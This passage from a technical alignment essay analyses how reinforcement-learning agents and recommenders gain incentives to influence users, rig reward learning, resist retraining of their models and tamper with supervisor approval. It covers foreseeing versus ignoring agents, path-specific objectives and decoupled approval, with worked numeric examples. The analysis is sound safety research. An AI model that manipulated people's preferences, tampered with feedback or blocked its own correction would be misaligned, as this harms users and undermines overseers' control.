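Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings to satisfy these assumptions only partly. They add that the choice of learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent it produces. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may produce foreseeing agents. Q-learning, which learns from the action that currently looks best, may produce ignoring ones.

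The same reasoning applies to the agent's predictive model. Suppose the reward function depends on the agent's internal summary of the situation. One model might encode 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A foreseeing agent may therefore have a reason to stop anyone from retraining its model, or to make sure the reward function changes to match. An ignoring agent has no such reason, so it is the better choice for designers who expect to correct the simulator later. The foreseeing agent's one advantage is that it protects its reward function from accidents.

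### Refitting on people the agent has influenced

Even if every simulation uses a single snapshot, the designers need data to estimate it. The literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) separates two ways in which a recommender shapes its own data. It retrains on feedback that exists only for the items it recommended, and its users change their preferences in response to what they see. Both can affect a refitted preference model, though the review concentrates on the first.

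In the two-feed example, the plain feed gets 4 clicks, and the provocative feed gets 3 from a user with their original opinions and 8 from one whose opinions it has changed. Assume that changed users still give the plain feed 4. If a share $f$ of the training data comes from changed users and the simulator predicts the average, the provocative feed scores $3 + 5f$, which exceeds the plain feed's 4 once $f$ passes 0.2. The agent then shows the provocative feed to everyone, the next round of data comes entirely from changed users, and the refitted simulator gives that feed 8.

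Within a single round, however, the agent gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions, because the simulator is already fixed when it computes the score. Even a bad simulator doesn't restore the incentive in that case, but the incentive appears if the agent's objective adds up the scores from several rounds. The provocative feed scores 1 click less than the plain feed in the round when it is shown and the simulator is still accurate, then 4 clicks more in every round after the refit.

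Some recent training methods revise the simulator deliberately. *EAU* (2026) trains agents against a simulated user that combines explicit rules with a language model, partly because language models playing users can reveal information they should withhold. As the trained agent's behaviour changes, a "meta-agent" revises the rules, the mix of rules and language model, and the persona instructions. This can be a sensible way to give the agent useful practice, but if the simulator also supplied an imputed value, the agent's behaviour in one phase of training would help set that value in the next.

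*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a short horizon may not be enough to make an agent safe. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

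The result changed under population-based training, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, as in the recommender simulation. Agents trained this way often cooperated, especially in large populations. A consistent cooperator earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for a consistent defector, so selection favours cooperators even though each learner tries to maximise only its present reward. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time because it usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated it mostly also received the reward for having cooperated on the previous step.

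Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when it is present but the learner behaves as if it were not. To keep this incentive hidden, they use their context swapping method, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner in that copy then gets the benefit of the previous learner's cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

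Context swapping did not work well in their recommender simulation, probably because influence lasts longer there than in the dilemma. The dilemma's state depends only on the previous move, so nothing a learner did is left when it returns to the same copy. Users' interests persist, so when 20 learners rotate through 20 copies, each learner returns after 20 steps to users it has helped to shape. The method therefore weakens the incentive without removing it. Farquhar and colleagues add that the copies diverge from the start, since nothing resets them to match the situation in which each new decision begins.

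### Learning the reward function from people

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can optimise the answers it gets from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to value and adopts the answer. The child will get a reward of 10 if it values banking and 1 if it values medicine. If it knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

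Armstrong and colleagues call this process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The stricter condition of being *uninfluenceable* requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. For instance, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals what they both think.

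A chess example shows why the stricter condition matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap changes which imputed value goes with which situation but not the average, so a designer who checked only that the average was the same for every action would miss the manipulation.

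Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent uses a counterfactual reward function, computed under a fixed safe policy. Everitt and colleagues give an algorithm for this. The agent predicts the states and reward updates that a candidate policy would produce, and infers from them what the user intends. It then works out which updates the user would have made under the safe policy, and uses those updates to score the candidate's states.

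The evidence in this calculation comes from a period when the agent was acting. It supports the counterfactual only if the way the user makes updates is stable and is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Suppose a user would correct nine out of ten mistakes under the safe policy, but corrects only two after months of flattery. An agent that learns the user's habits after the flattery will assume that the user would also correct only two out of ten under the safe policy. The flattery has then changed the imputed reward function, even though the calculation formally describes a world without it.

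A perfectly accurate simulator would remove this problem but leave another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent knows exactly how users make updates but not whether this one would have asked for rocks or diamonds, and that the two are equally likely. Collecting the right item scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent's expected score is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it learns the answer first, so it would give up anything less than 1 point to find out. This gives it a reason to extract the answer, though not to change it, and a forceful interrogation scores as well as a polite question if both yield the same information. Predicting more accurately how users make updates wouldn't help, because the agent lacks a fact about this particular user.

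Counterfactual reward functions can also make an agent too independent, because it may disregard a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the method with an agent that ignores future changes to the learning process. Such an agent has no reason to prevent those changes, so if the counterfactual calculation causes problems, the user can replace it with a process that returns the current reward function.

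### A simulator that reads the agent's words

An agent can influence a simulator without changing its code or training data, because the agent's writing may be part of the simulator's input. The evaluator that reads a sales pitch, discussed in the previous section, is a possible example. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that when language models simulate users, even traits that should be fixed can shift with the conversation.

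Designers usually describe a simulated user in a few words, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the language model fills in the rest from context. Suppose two health-coaching agents talk to this man, one in technical terms and the other in general terms. The model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active person with the other, because that makes each conversation coherent. If $L$ is the short description, $X$ the full set of the user's traits and $A$ the agent he talks to, a fair comparison requires drawing the traits from $P(X \mid L)$ for both coaches, but the language model in effect draws them from $P(X \mid A, L)$.

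Suppose athletes would rate either coach 9 and everyone else would rate either coach 5. If the model simulates an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the other, the average ratings are 8.2 and 6.2. The technical coach scores 2 points higher even though no individual would prefer it.

Lin and colleagues tested six language models as simulated users. In one experiment, the simulated user discussed a film or book with an agent instructed to be either positive or negative about it. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked about the user's race, citizenship and politics, and whether the user had heard of the film or book before. Persuasion can't change a person's race or what they had heard of before the conversation, yet for many of the models the answers differed substantially between the positive and negative agents. Small samples produce some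 difference by chance, but two of the smallest and oldest models showed very little in the film conversations. Lin and colleagues think these differences naturally result from a strong ability to infer unstated context, which suggests that more capable simulators won't necessarily be better at holding a trait fixed.

This makes the imputed value depend on the action, but whether it leads to influence over real people depends on the trait. A recommendation can't change a customer's race, so an agent that exploited this drift would only learn phrases that make the simulator infer an easily pleased customer. With political opinions, however, the words that lead a simulator to infer a radical user may also help to radicalise a real one, and the agent's reward would rise as it found more of them.

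### Frozen or refreshed

Never updating the snapshot would block most of these routes, but people change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, initially approves of and optimises for that from then on. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Updating the model of his preferences would let the chatbot respond to his progress, but it would also reward the chatbot for steering him towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

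The strength of that incentive depends on when the refresh happens. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system loses 100 points for showing him the first theory and gains 100 for each later one. If the simulation refreshes Bob's opinions partway through, showing him a theory just before the refresh raises the total score only if at least two steps remain afterwards. With one step left, the gain only cancels the loss. So designers can refresh safely if nothing that trains or selects the agent rewards it for what happens after the refresh. That condition is hard to meet, as population-based training shows, and it also prevents the agent from planning for changes the user would welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, including the frozen and the continuously refreshed ones, and found that each either allowed undesirable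 influence or was too cautious to be practical.

Some simulators keep a user's preferences from both before and after recommendations influence them. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) studies how recommendations change people over time. It gives each simulated user a base profile, drawn from a real person's history, and a second profile that changes during the simulation. A designer computing a path-specific reward could take imputed preferences from the base profile, but not from the second one, which already includes the effects of the recommendations.

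Even the base profile is only as accurate as the history used to build it. Holtman points out that a recommender with a frozen model needs a fairly accurate picture of each person's original opinions, and that one person's past clicks rarely provide it. In practice, designers would have to pool data from many users, for example by sorting them into interest groups. But a group includes both new users and people who have been reading recommended posts for years, so its average mixes original opinions with influenced ones.

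Training on a single post per user would avoid the mixture, but Holtman warns that it would leave far less data and perhaps make recommendations much worse. Users may also react to the system's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who are aware of this influence can limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less recommended content. A model fitted to their clicks could easily treat that caution as a lack of interest.

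## Counterfactuals that the data cannot settle

Even if the designers avoid all of these mistakes and impute exactly the right value, the simulator still has to predict the reward for that value combined with the other effects of the agent's action. It learns this from real-world data, where an action often changes the protected variable and several other things at once. Two simulators can therefore fit the data equally well but give different predictions about whether influence increases the agent's reward.

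### The mace and the longsword

Armstrong and Gorman illustrate this with an online game that sells weapons. An algorithm matches a new player against a better one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys the same one. The protected variable is the player's ranking of the weapons, $R$. To stop the algorithm from profiting by changing $R$, the designers reward it for the purchase the player would have made with their original ranking.

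In one version of the example, this works. The shop sells a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better in a fight. Either opponent teaches the new player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the simulated player considers the two swords equal and buys the cheaper one, whichever opponent they met.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A mace needs a different technique, so watching an expert use one also changes what the player knows about fighting, $K$. In the data, players who met the longsword have sword skills and their original ranking, while players who met the mace have mace skills and an inflated opinion of maces. The simulation needs a player who has learned to use a mace without coming to think more highly of it, and the data contain no such player.

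Some invented numbers show what follows. Players spend 10 after a longsword match and 30 after a mace match. Let $r$ and $k$ be 0 for a player's original ranking and for sword skills, and 1 for the inflated ranking and for mace skills. A simple model of spending is

$$\text{purchase} = 10 + 20\,(w_R\, r + w_K\, k).$$

In every record, $r$ and $k$ are equal, so the model fits perfectly whenever $w_R + w_K = 1$. When the simulation holds the ranking at $r = 0$, the mace match still brings in $10 + 20w_K$. If arranging that match costs the company 2, the agent will arrange it whenever $w_K$ is above 0.1. The protection works only if the model puts at least 90% of the weight on the ranking, but every other split fits the data equally well.

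The right split between knowledge and the ranking is also unknown. Perhaps players who can swing a mace would buy one for that reason alone, in which case the objective permits the sale, because it lets knowledge vary. If the true $w_K$ is 1, the ranking has no effect on spending and there was never an incentive to distort it. If it is 0, the whole gain of 20 comes from the distortion. The designers therefore can't tell whether their simulator has an error, or how large it is.

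As in the slang example, the test detects no restored incentive, because a match that taught the mace technique without changing the ranking would get the same score. Armstrong and Gorman expect such cases to be common. The knowledge that typically follows a manipulative match also typically precedes a large purchase, and there is no general reason for restoring $R$ to cancel that association completely.

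### How training divides the credit

When the data don't determine the weights, the training method does. Take linear regression, trained by gradient descent from weights of zero. Among all the perfect fits, it arrives at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the model's inputs include $R$ and $n$ proxies that always move with it. Training then minimises

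$$w_R^2 + w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_R + w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1,$$

and the solution gives every input the same weight, $1/(n+1)$. Holding $R$ fixed removes one of these equal shares and leaves $n/(n+1)$ of the gain.

| Proxies | Share of the gain left | Gain left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 16 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 18 |

One proxy is enough to make the mace match worthwhile at a cost of 2. Nine proxies would not be unusual for a recommender, since a user's opinions tend to show in their vocabulary, the accounts they follow, the jokes they share and much else.

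The equal division assumes that all the inputs have the same scale. If the designers feed in $R$ on a scale $c$ times as large, the proxies' share of the credit falls to $n/(n + c^2)$. With one proxy and $c = 10$, that is about 1%, or 0.2 out of 20, and the mace match is no longer worthwhile for the agent. Designers can therefore easily shift credit towards the protected variable, at least in a linear model with $R$ as an explicit input. But the credit then depends on their choice of scale rather than on evidence about what caused the sales. If mace skills really do help sell maces, the agent loses that legitimate gain as well. Large neural networks don't follow this formula, but they too need something besides the data to choose between equally good fits.

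### Rare exceptions

Real variables are seldom perfectly correlated. A few players may learn the mace technique and keep their original ranking, and with enough of them the weights are no longer arbitrary. Armstrong and Gorman warn that such players may be atypical, like an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. In the numbers above, the artist has $r = 0$ and $k = 1$ and spends 30, so a model that relies on this case sets $w_K = 1$, and the agent plans for every player as if they were the artist.

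In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how much a strong but imperfect correlation harms reward models, which learn from people's choices between two chatbot answers and then score new answers. Their data included ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the correct reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, used it to decide which answer won each comparison, and hid the ratings from the models. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data and tested the models on new answers, some with the same correlation and some with a negative one.

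| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The usual check, accuracy on new data of the same kind, barely reveals the problem, while accuracy on the reversed data drops by almost 7 points. The correlation doesn't explain all of the difference, because a gap of about 5 points remains even with no training correlation. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, so this situation is ordinary. Whenever a simulator for a path-specific objective runs, its conditions are closer to those in the last column, because holding a variable fixed while its proxies change deliberately breaks their correlation.

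In this experiment, more data would eventually solve the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested a case with no exceptions in the training data. One group of simulated users judged answers by how helpful they were and another by how harmless, and each group mostly saw its own type of prompt. The models then had to predict each group's judgements on the other group's prompts. When the groups' prompts did not overlap in training, all three designs they tried scored just under 55%. When there was some overlap, one design did much better than a plain reward model. That design trains a second network to predict the user's objective from the first network's summary of the text, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. A better architecture can therefore make good use of a small overlap, but it can't make up for having none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately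 varying the relevant factors when collecting data.

### Three replies

Holtman redrew Armstrong and Gorman's diagram with gameplay knowledge as a separate node, and pointed out that designers who worry about knowledge can hold it fixed too. With the numbers above, the mace match then gains 10 and loses 2, so the agent prefers the longsword. But a match then also earns nothing for teaching the player a technique they would enjoy.

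Knowledge is only one of the remaining routes to a sale. In Holtman's example, if an opponent wins the fight and steals everything the player owns, the player will buy replacements. Designers could keep finding and closing such routes, but each closure would leave the agent less able to do its job. Holtman remarks that a random number generator would be a simpler way to get the same result. Stopping early is also risky. With nine proxies and the minimum-norm solution, designers who fix the ranking and eight of the proxies still leave a gain of 2, which equals the cost of the mace match.

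Everitt and colleagues suggest training on users who have each seen only one post, which provides the missing combination of provocative posts and original opinions more directly. Users decide whether to click before reading the post, so it can't yet have changed their minds. But this method loses data and depends on the order of events. In the game, the player loses, revises their ranking and then goes shopping, so even a first match produces both changes before the first purchase. The simulator also can't learn from single posts how something a user legitimately learned from one post affects their response to the next.

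Everitt and colleagues accepted Armstrong and Gorman's objection to the concept itself. They changed their term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than a side effect.

Both are right about what they describe, but we can't tell from the data which description fits the game. Whether distorting the ranking is a means or a side effect depends on the true value of $w_R$, though it makes little difference to someone who has paid 30 for a mace they didn't need.

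### Holding a variable fixed inside a learned model

In the game, $R$ was an input with a label. A simulator of real users would more likely be a world model, which is a neural network that compresses what it observes into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. To hold a user's opinions fixed, the designers would have to find the numbers that represent those opinions and overwrite them.

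The numbers in a world model's latent state need not correspond to separate things in the world. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a knife next to it. If one latent number mixes the positions of the two objects, a change meant for the cup also shifts the knife. The mixing doesn't make the model's predictions worse. In the family of world models the paper covers, the training objective recovers the true factors only up to a rotation, and when those factors follow independent normal distributions, no statistic of the latent state can detect the rotation.

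A small calculation shows what this does to a protected variable. Suppose a user has an opinion $z_1$ and some knowledge $z_2$, and the model stores

$$h_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The agent's action raises the opinion from 0 to 1 and leaves the knowledge at 0, so both stored numbers rise to about 0.71. The designers notice that $h_1$ goes up and down with opinions and reset it to 0. The model now represents a user with an opinion of 0.5 and knowledge of −0.5. Half of the influence remains, and the simulated user has lost knowledge even though the real user's knowledge did not change.

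Zheng and colleagues propose a way to undo the mixing. Each true factor affects a set of observed variables, which they call its footprint. Their method rotates the latent state to make the total size of its numbers' footprints as small as possible. They prove that this separates the factors if no two have identical footprints and their effects don't cancel exactly. In tests on synthetic data and rendered images, the method separated the factors when their footprints differed, even by one variable. When two factors had identical footprints, it could separate them from the other factors but not from each other.

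This is promising for a protected variable that leaves at least one trace of its own. A political opinion and the slang that goes with it may not meet this condition, since both might show up in exactly the same clicks, searches and comments. Because the method doesn't label the factors it finds, someone also has to work out which one is the opinion.

A protected variable may also be spread across several parts of the latent state. *Compact but Moving* (2026) cites experiments in which neural networks spread meaningful variables over several dimensions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes between the information researchers can decode from a latent state and the part of the state that changes the model's later predictions when altered.

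The difference matters when designers check the protection. They might train a classifier to infer opinions from a few latent numbers, overwrite those numbers, and confirm that the classifier now outputs the original opinions. But if the model predicts clicks from a second copy of the opinions stored elsewhere, the overwrite won't change the predicted clicks. Designers should therefore check the predictions as well as the classifier's output.

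Good performance on a task is weak evidence that a world model can predict counterfactuals accurately. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that the agents TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 can earn high rewards even though their latent predictions become inaccurate within a few steps. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), even a latent state that is sufficient for forward prediction may be unsuitable for counterfactuals, because changing one thing in it can change many others.

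Building causal structure into a world model seems to improve its counterfactual predictions. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, added a causal module to several models and measured how often they ranked the correct counterfactual outcome first. On a physics benchmark, one model's score rose from 11.0 to 41.0, and the average improvement over eight models was 102.5%. If the score is a percentage, as is usual, the improved model still ranked a wrong outcome first more than half the time. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) leaves open whether ordinary predictive models could do equally well on unfamiliar interventions with the same computing power. Physics is also an easier case because researchers can rerun the simulated experiment to find the right answer, which they can't do with a voter.

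### One user with two histories

In the game, an experiment could create the missing player, for instance by teaching the mace technique in a video with no defeat. But some objectives that span more than one step depend on quantities that no experiment can measure.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the AIDS drug AZT to illustrate a counterfactual that data cannot settle. In their simplified diagram, the drug can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and headaches with painkillers, and everything except the headaches directly affects survival. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Each patient would then have the lungs that AZT produces, but antibiotics chosen for the lungs they would have had without AZT. The answer depends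 on how often the same patient would get pneumonia both with the drug and without it, which no trial can measure because no patient can both take AZT and go without it at the same time.

The same question about painkillers can be answered from the data. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation uses headaches only as they would be without AZT.

In general, let $G$ be the full diagram and $g$ the part containing the paths that should count. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along $g$ if some variable $W$ between them has all of the following:

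- a path from $X$ to $W$ inside $g$,
- a path from $W$ to $Y$ inside $g$,
- a path from $W$ to $Y$ that exists in $G$ but not in $g$.

They call $W$ a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if $X$ had one value along one path and a different value along another. If there is no such variable, experiments do determine the effect, provided no hidden factor influences two or more variables in the diagram.

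Farquhar and colleagues restate this result, writing that the effect is not identifiable "if and only if there is no node" of this kind. The "no" looks like a slip, because their next sentence gives $S_1$, the unprotected part of the world after the first action, as an example of such a node. They conclude that path-specific effects are not identifiable from experiments except over a single time step.

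$S_1$ meets the criterion because it affects later rewards both directly and through the protected variable. To score the post that leads a user to a forum that changes their opinions, the simulator has to treat the user as a forum member when it predicts their clicks, but as someone who never joined when it predicts their beliefs. With a single time step, the action affects $S_1$ and the protected variable separately, so the simulator doesn't have to give any variable two different values.

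The core of the proof is a pair of models with three equally common kinds of people. Each table entry gives a person's outcome without the action, then with it.

| Kind of person | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | no, yes | yes, yes |
| B | yes, no | yes, no |
| C | yes, no | no, no |

In both models, two thirds of people have the outcome "yes" without the action and one third have it with the action. An experiment reveals only these fractions, because it observes each person under one condition. But the action changes everyone's outcome in the first model and only a third of people's outcomes in the second. Any calculation that needs the share of people who would have "yes" either way will therefore use 0 under the first model and one third under the second.

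### Two simulators that fit every experiment

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent does. Suppose a provocative feed $m$ and the default feed would each engage half of all users. Users who engage with either feed develop an interest in its topic, and this interest is the protected variable. The agent earns 1 if a user engages and has the interest, and 0 otherwise. Without protection, $m$ is worth 0.5, since everyone who engages also becomes interested.

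The path-specific score combines engagement under $m$ with the interest the same user would have had under the default, so a user counts only if they would engage with both feeds. The experiments show that each feed engages half the users, but not how many users would engage with both. In the simulator, that number depends on whether the programmer generates both runs from the same random numbers or from separate ones, a choice the programmer probably wouldn't think of as an assumption about people.

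| Assumption in the simulator | Users who engage with both | Score of $m$ | Choice against a harmless action worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same users engage with both feeds | 50% | 0.5 | $m$ |
| Engagement with each feed is independent | 25% | 0.25 | the harmless action |
| No user engages with both | 0% | 0 | the harmless action |

All three simulators match the results of every possible experiment, including those that set engagement or interest directly. The agent chooses $m$ whenever the overlap exceeds 30% of users, which requires a correlation of only 0.2 between engaging with one feed and engaging with the other.

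Any of these simulators could be right. If the same users engage with both feeds, $m$ gives nobody an interest that the default would not have given them, and its correct score is the full 0.5. But if engagement with one feed is independent of engagement with the other, a quarter of users gain an interest they would not have had under the default, another quarter lack one they would have had, and a simulator that assumes the same users engage with both overrates $m$ by 0.25. By the test for a restored incentive, this is an ordinary overestimate and not a leak, because the imputed interest comes from the default and would stay the same if $m$ stopped creating interests. Yet $m$ gets the same score it would have had with no protection, even though half the users end up with different interests than under the default.

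*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result for learned simulators. Suppose the outcome of action A is a random number $U$, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The outcome of action B could be either $U$ or $1 - U$. Both have the same distribution, so the data would look the same in either case. But if someone got 0.9 under action A, they would have got 0.9 under action B in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A simulator can relabel its random numbers separately for each action without changing any factual prediction, so neither more data nor a larger network can determine which labelling is right.

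*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two simulated futures can each look plausible and still not be comparable if hidden circumstances differ between them. In the feed example, those circumstances are whatever makes a particular user inclined to engage that day.

### Bounds and extra assumptions

Sometimes the experiments narrow the answer enough to make a choice. If a share $p$ of users engage with $m$ and a share $q$ with the default, the share who would engage with both lies between

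$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p, q).$$

With $p = q = 0.5$, the range is 0 to 0.5, which includes the threshold of 0.3. If only a fifth of users engaged with each feed, the upper limit would be 0.2, and the harmless action would win under any assumption.

Knowing more about the users narrows the range further. Suppose half of them engage 90% of the time with either feed, and the other half 10% of the time. The bounds are 0.8 to 0.9 for the first group and 0 to 0.1 for the second, so the average lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Now $m$ certainly scores higher than the harmless action, which is the right result because most of the people it engages would have become interested anyway. If instead one group engages with $m$ 90% of the time and with the default 10%, and the other group does the reverse, the average lies between 0 and 0.1 and the harmless action scores higher. Traits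 that predict engagement, recorded before the agent acts, are therefore useful even if they don't remove all the uncertainty.

When the range still includes the alternative's score, designers have to make an assumption. Avin and colleagues note that linear models avoid this problem. If the agent earned half a point for engagement and half a point for interest, regardless of whether they occurred in the same user, the score of $m$ would be 0.5 under all three assumptions in the table. The problem arises when the reward depends on the combination, which is common with people because a post's appeal usually depends on what the reader already believes.

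Another assumption is that people keep their rank, so that the people most engaged by one feed are also the most engaged by the other. This assumption selects the first row of the table. Designers can also assume independence, which Farquhar and colleagues mention as an option for simulated environments. Independence can be true in a simulation because the programmer decides where the random numbers come from, but that doesn't make it true of the users the simulation is supposed to represent.

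*Counterfactual World Models* makes more progress with physical systems. To estimate where a boat in a hidden current would have ended up on a different heading, the method takes its actual final position, which already includes the effect of the current, and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. The estimate is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add up, and close to exact over short periods if the two act as separate forces. On four simulators, the method raised the explained share of the variation in counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining the model.

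The method works badly when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. Persuasion may well work this way, since the same post can greatly change a credulous reader's views and leave a sceptical reader's views as they were. One warning sign is that outcomes vary more under one action than under another. But the absence of that sign proves little, and in the feed example both feeds produce exactly the same spread of outcomes. The method also needs an observed outcome, so it could help to score an interaction that has already happened, but not one that the agent is still planning.

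*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead develops a theory limited to effects that a future randomised trial could test, such as those of a new treatment that acts along one path and not the others. In most cases its results match those of the counterfactual approach, but they can differ when there is a recanting witness, so the theory offers no general way to recover the original multi-step quantity.

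The overview *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* lists other substitutes, including randomised interventional effects. These give each user an interest drawn at random from the whole population under the default, instead of the interest that user would have had. In the feed example, $m$ then scores 0.25 whatever the true overlap is, and experiments can confirm that number. This score is too low if the same people engage with everything and too high if nobody engages with both feeds.

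The policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues recommend already makes a similar substitution. Their formal definition keeps the same background randomness for the action and the default, but their practical recipe draws the imputed value from its predicted distribution, given the situation at the moment of decision. For users who look alike at that moment, this is the independent case, so in the feed example the definition allows any value from 0 to 0.5 and the recipe returns 0.25. Designers who use the recipe have a well-defined objective, but it may differ from the one in the formal definition.

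The fixed-state baseline avoids the ambiguity. If no user has the interest at the start, it stays absent in the simulation and $m$ scores 0, however the two kinds of engagement overlap. An experiment could in principle check this, because the calculation no longer depends on what the same user would have done under another action. But the experimenter would have to keep people's interests from changing while they used the feed, and the data contain no such users.

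## Decoupled approval when corruption depends on the question asked

Decoupled approval doesn't need the missing users, because a supervisor judges the actions. The protected variable is now the supervisor's feedback, which the agent could corrupt by pressing a button that adds points to its score or by changing the supervisor's mind. Uesato and colleagues prove a guarantee against this, but it holds only if the corruption affects every question alike, and that condition will often fail with real supervisors.

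### One round of the algorithm

Their first algorithm adapts policy gradients, a standard training method in which each piece of feedback directly adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$. One round goes like this:

1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
2. It samples an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$, then samples a query $k$ from the same policy, independently of $a$.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to the next state $s'$.
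4. The supervisor's true approval of the query is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$. The function $c$ describes whatever corruption the feedback has suffered in state $s'$.
5. The agent updates its parameters with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and the feedback sets the size and sign of the step. The action $a$ does not appear in the update, so it can affect the update only through $s'$. The agent also ignores all later feedback, because the supervisor's approval is supposed to already account for long-run consequences. If the agent always asked about the action it took, so that $k = a$, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method with approval as the reward.

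Now assume that the corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the state but not on the query. Leaving out $\alpha$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The second term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. Its last factor is zero:

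$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Only the first term remains, and it is the update that uncorrupted approval would have produced.

For example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for a good action $b$ and 0 for a tampering action $m$, and that $m$ adds 20 to whatever answer comes next. If the agent currently takes $m$ a fifth of the time, queries about $m$ get 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average and queries about $b$ get 5, so the good action still scores 1 higher. An agent that always asked about the action it had just taken would get 20 for $m$ and 1 for $b$.

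The proof is about averages, but in any single round the extra 20 points go to whichever query the agent happened to ask, so heavy tampering makes learning noisy. The proof also doesn't show that training a neural network ends at the best policy. Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 small random problems in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. It earned at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, while the version without a separate query did so in 35%.

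Some corruption that the theorem doesn't cover is also harmless. If tampering replaced each affected answer with the same number instead of adding to it, a fifth of the answers in the example would carry no information. The average gap between $b$ and $m$ would shrink from 1 to 0.8, so the agent would learn more slowly, but it would still learn to prefer $b$.

### Actions that raise their own approval

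Let $c(a,k)$ be the amount that taking action $a$ adds to the approval of query $k$. The average error on a query is then

$$e(k) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a,k),$$

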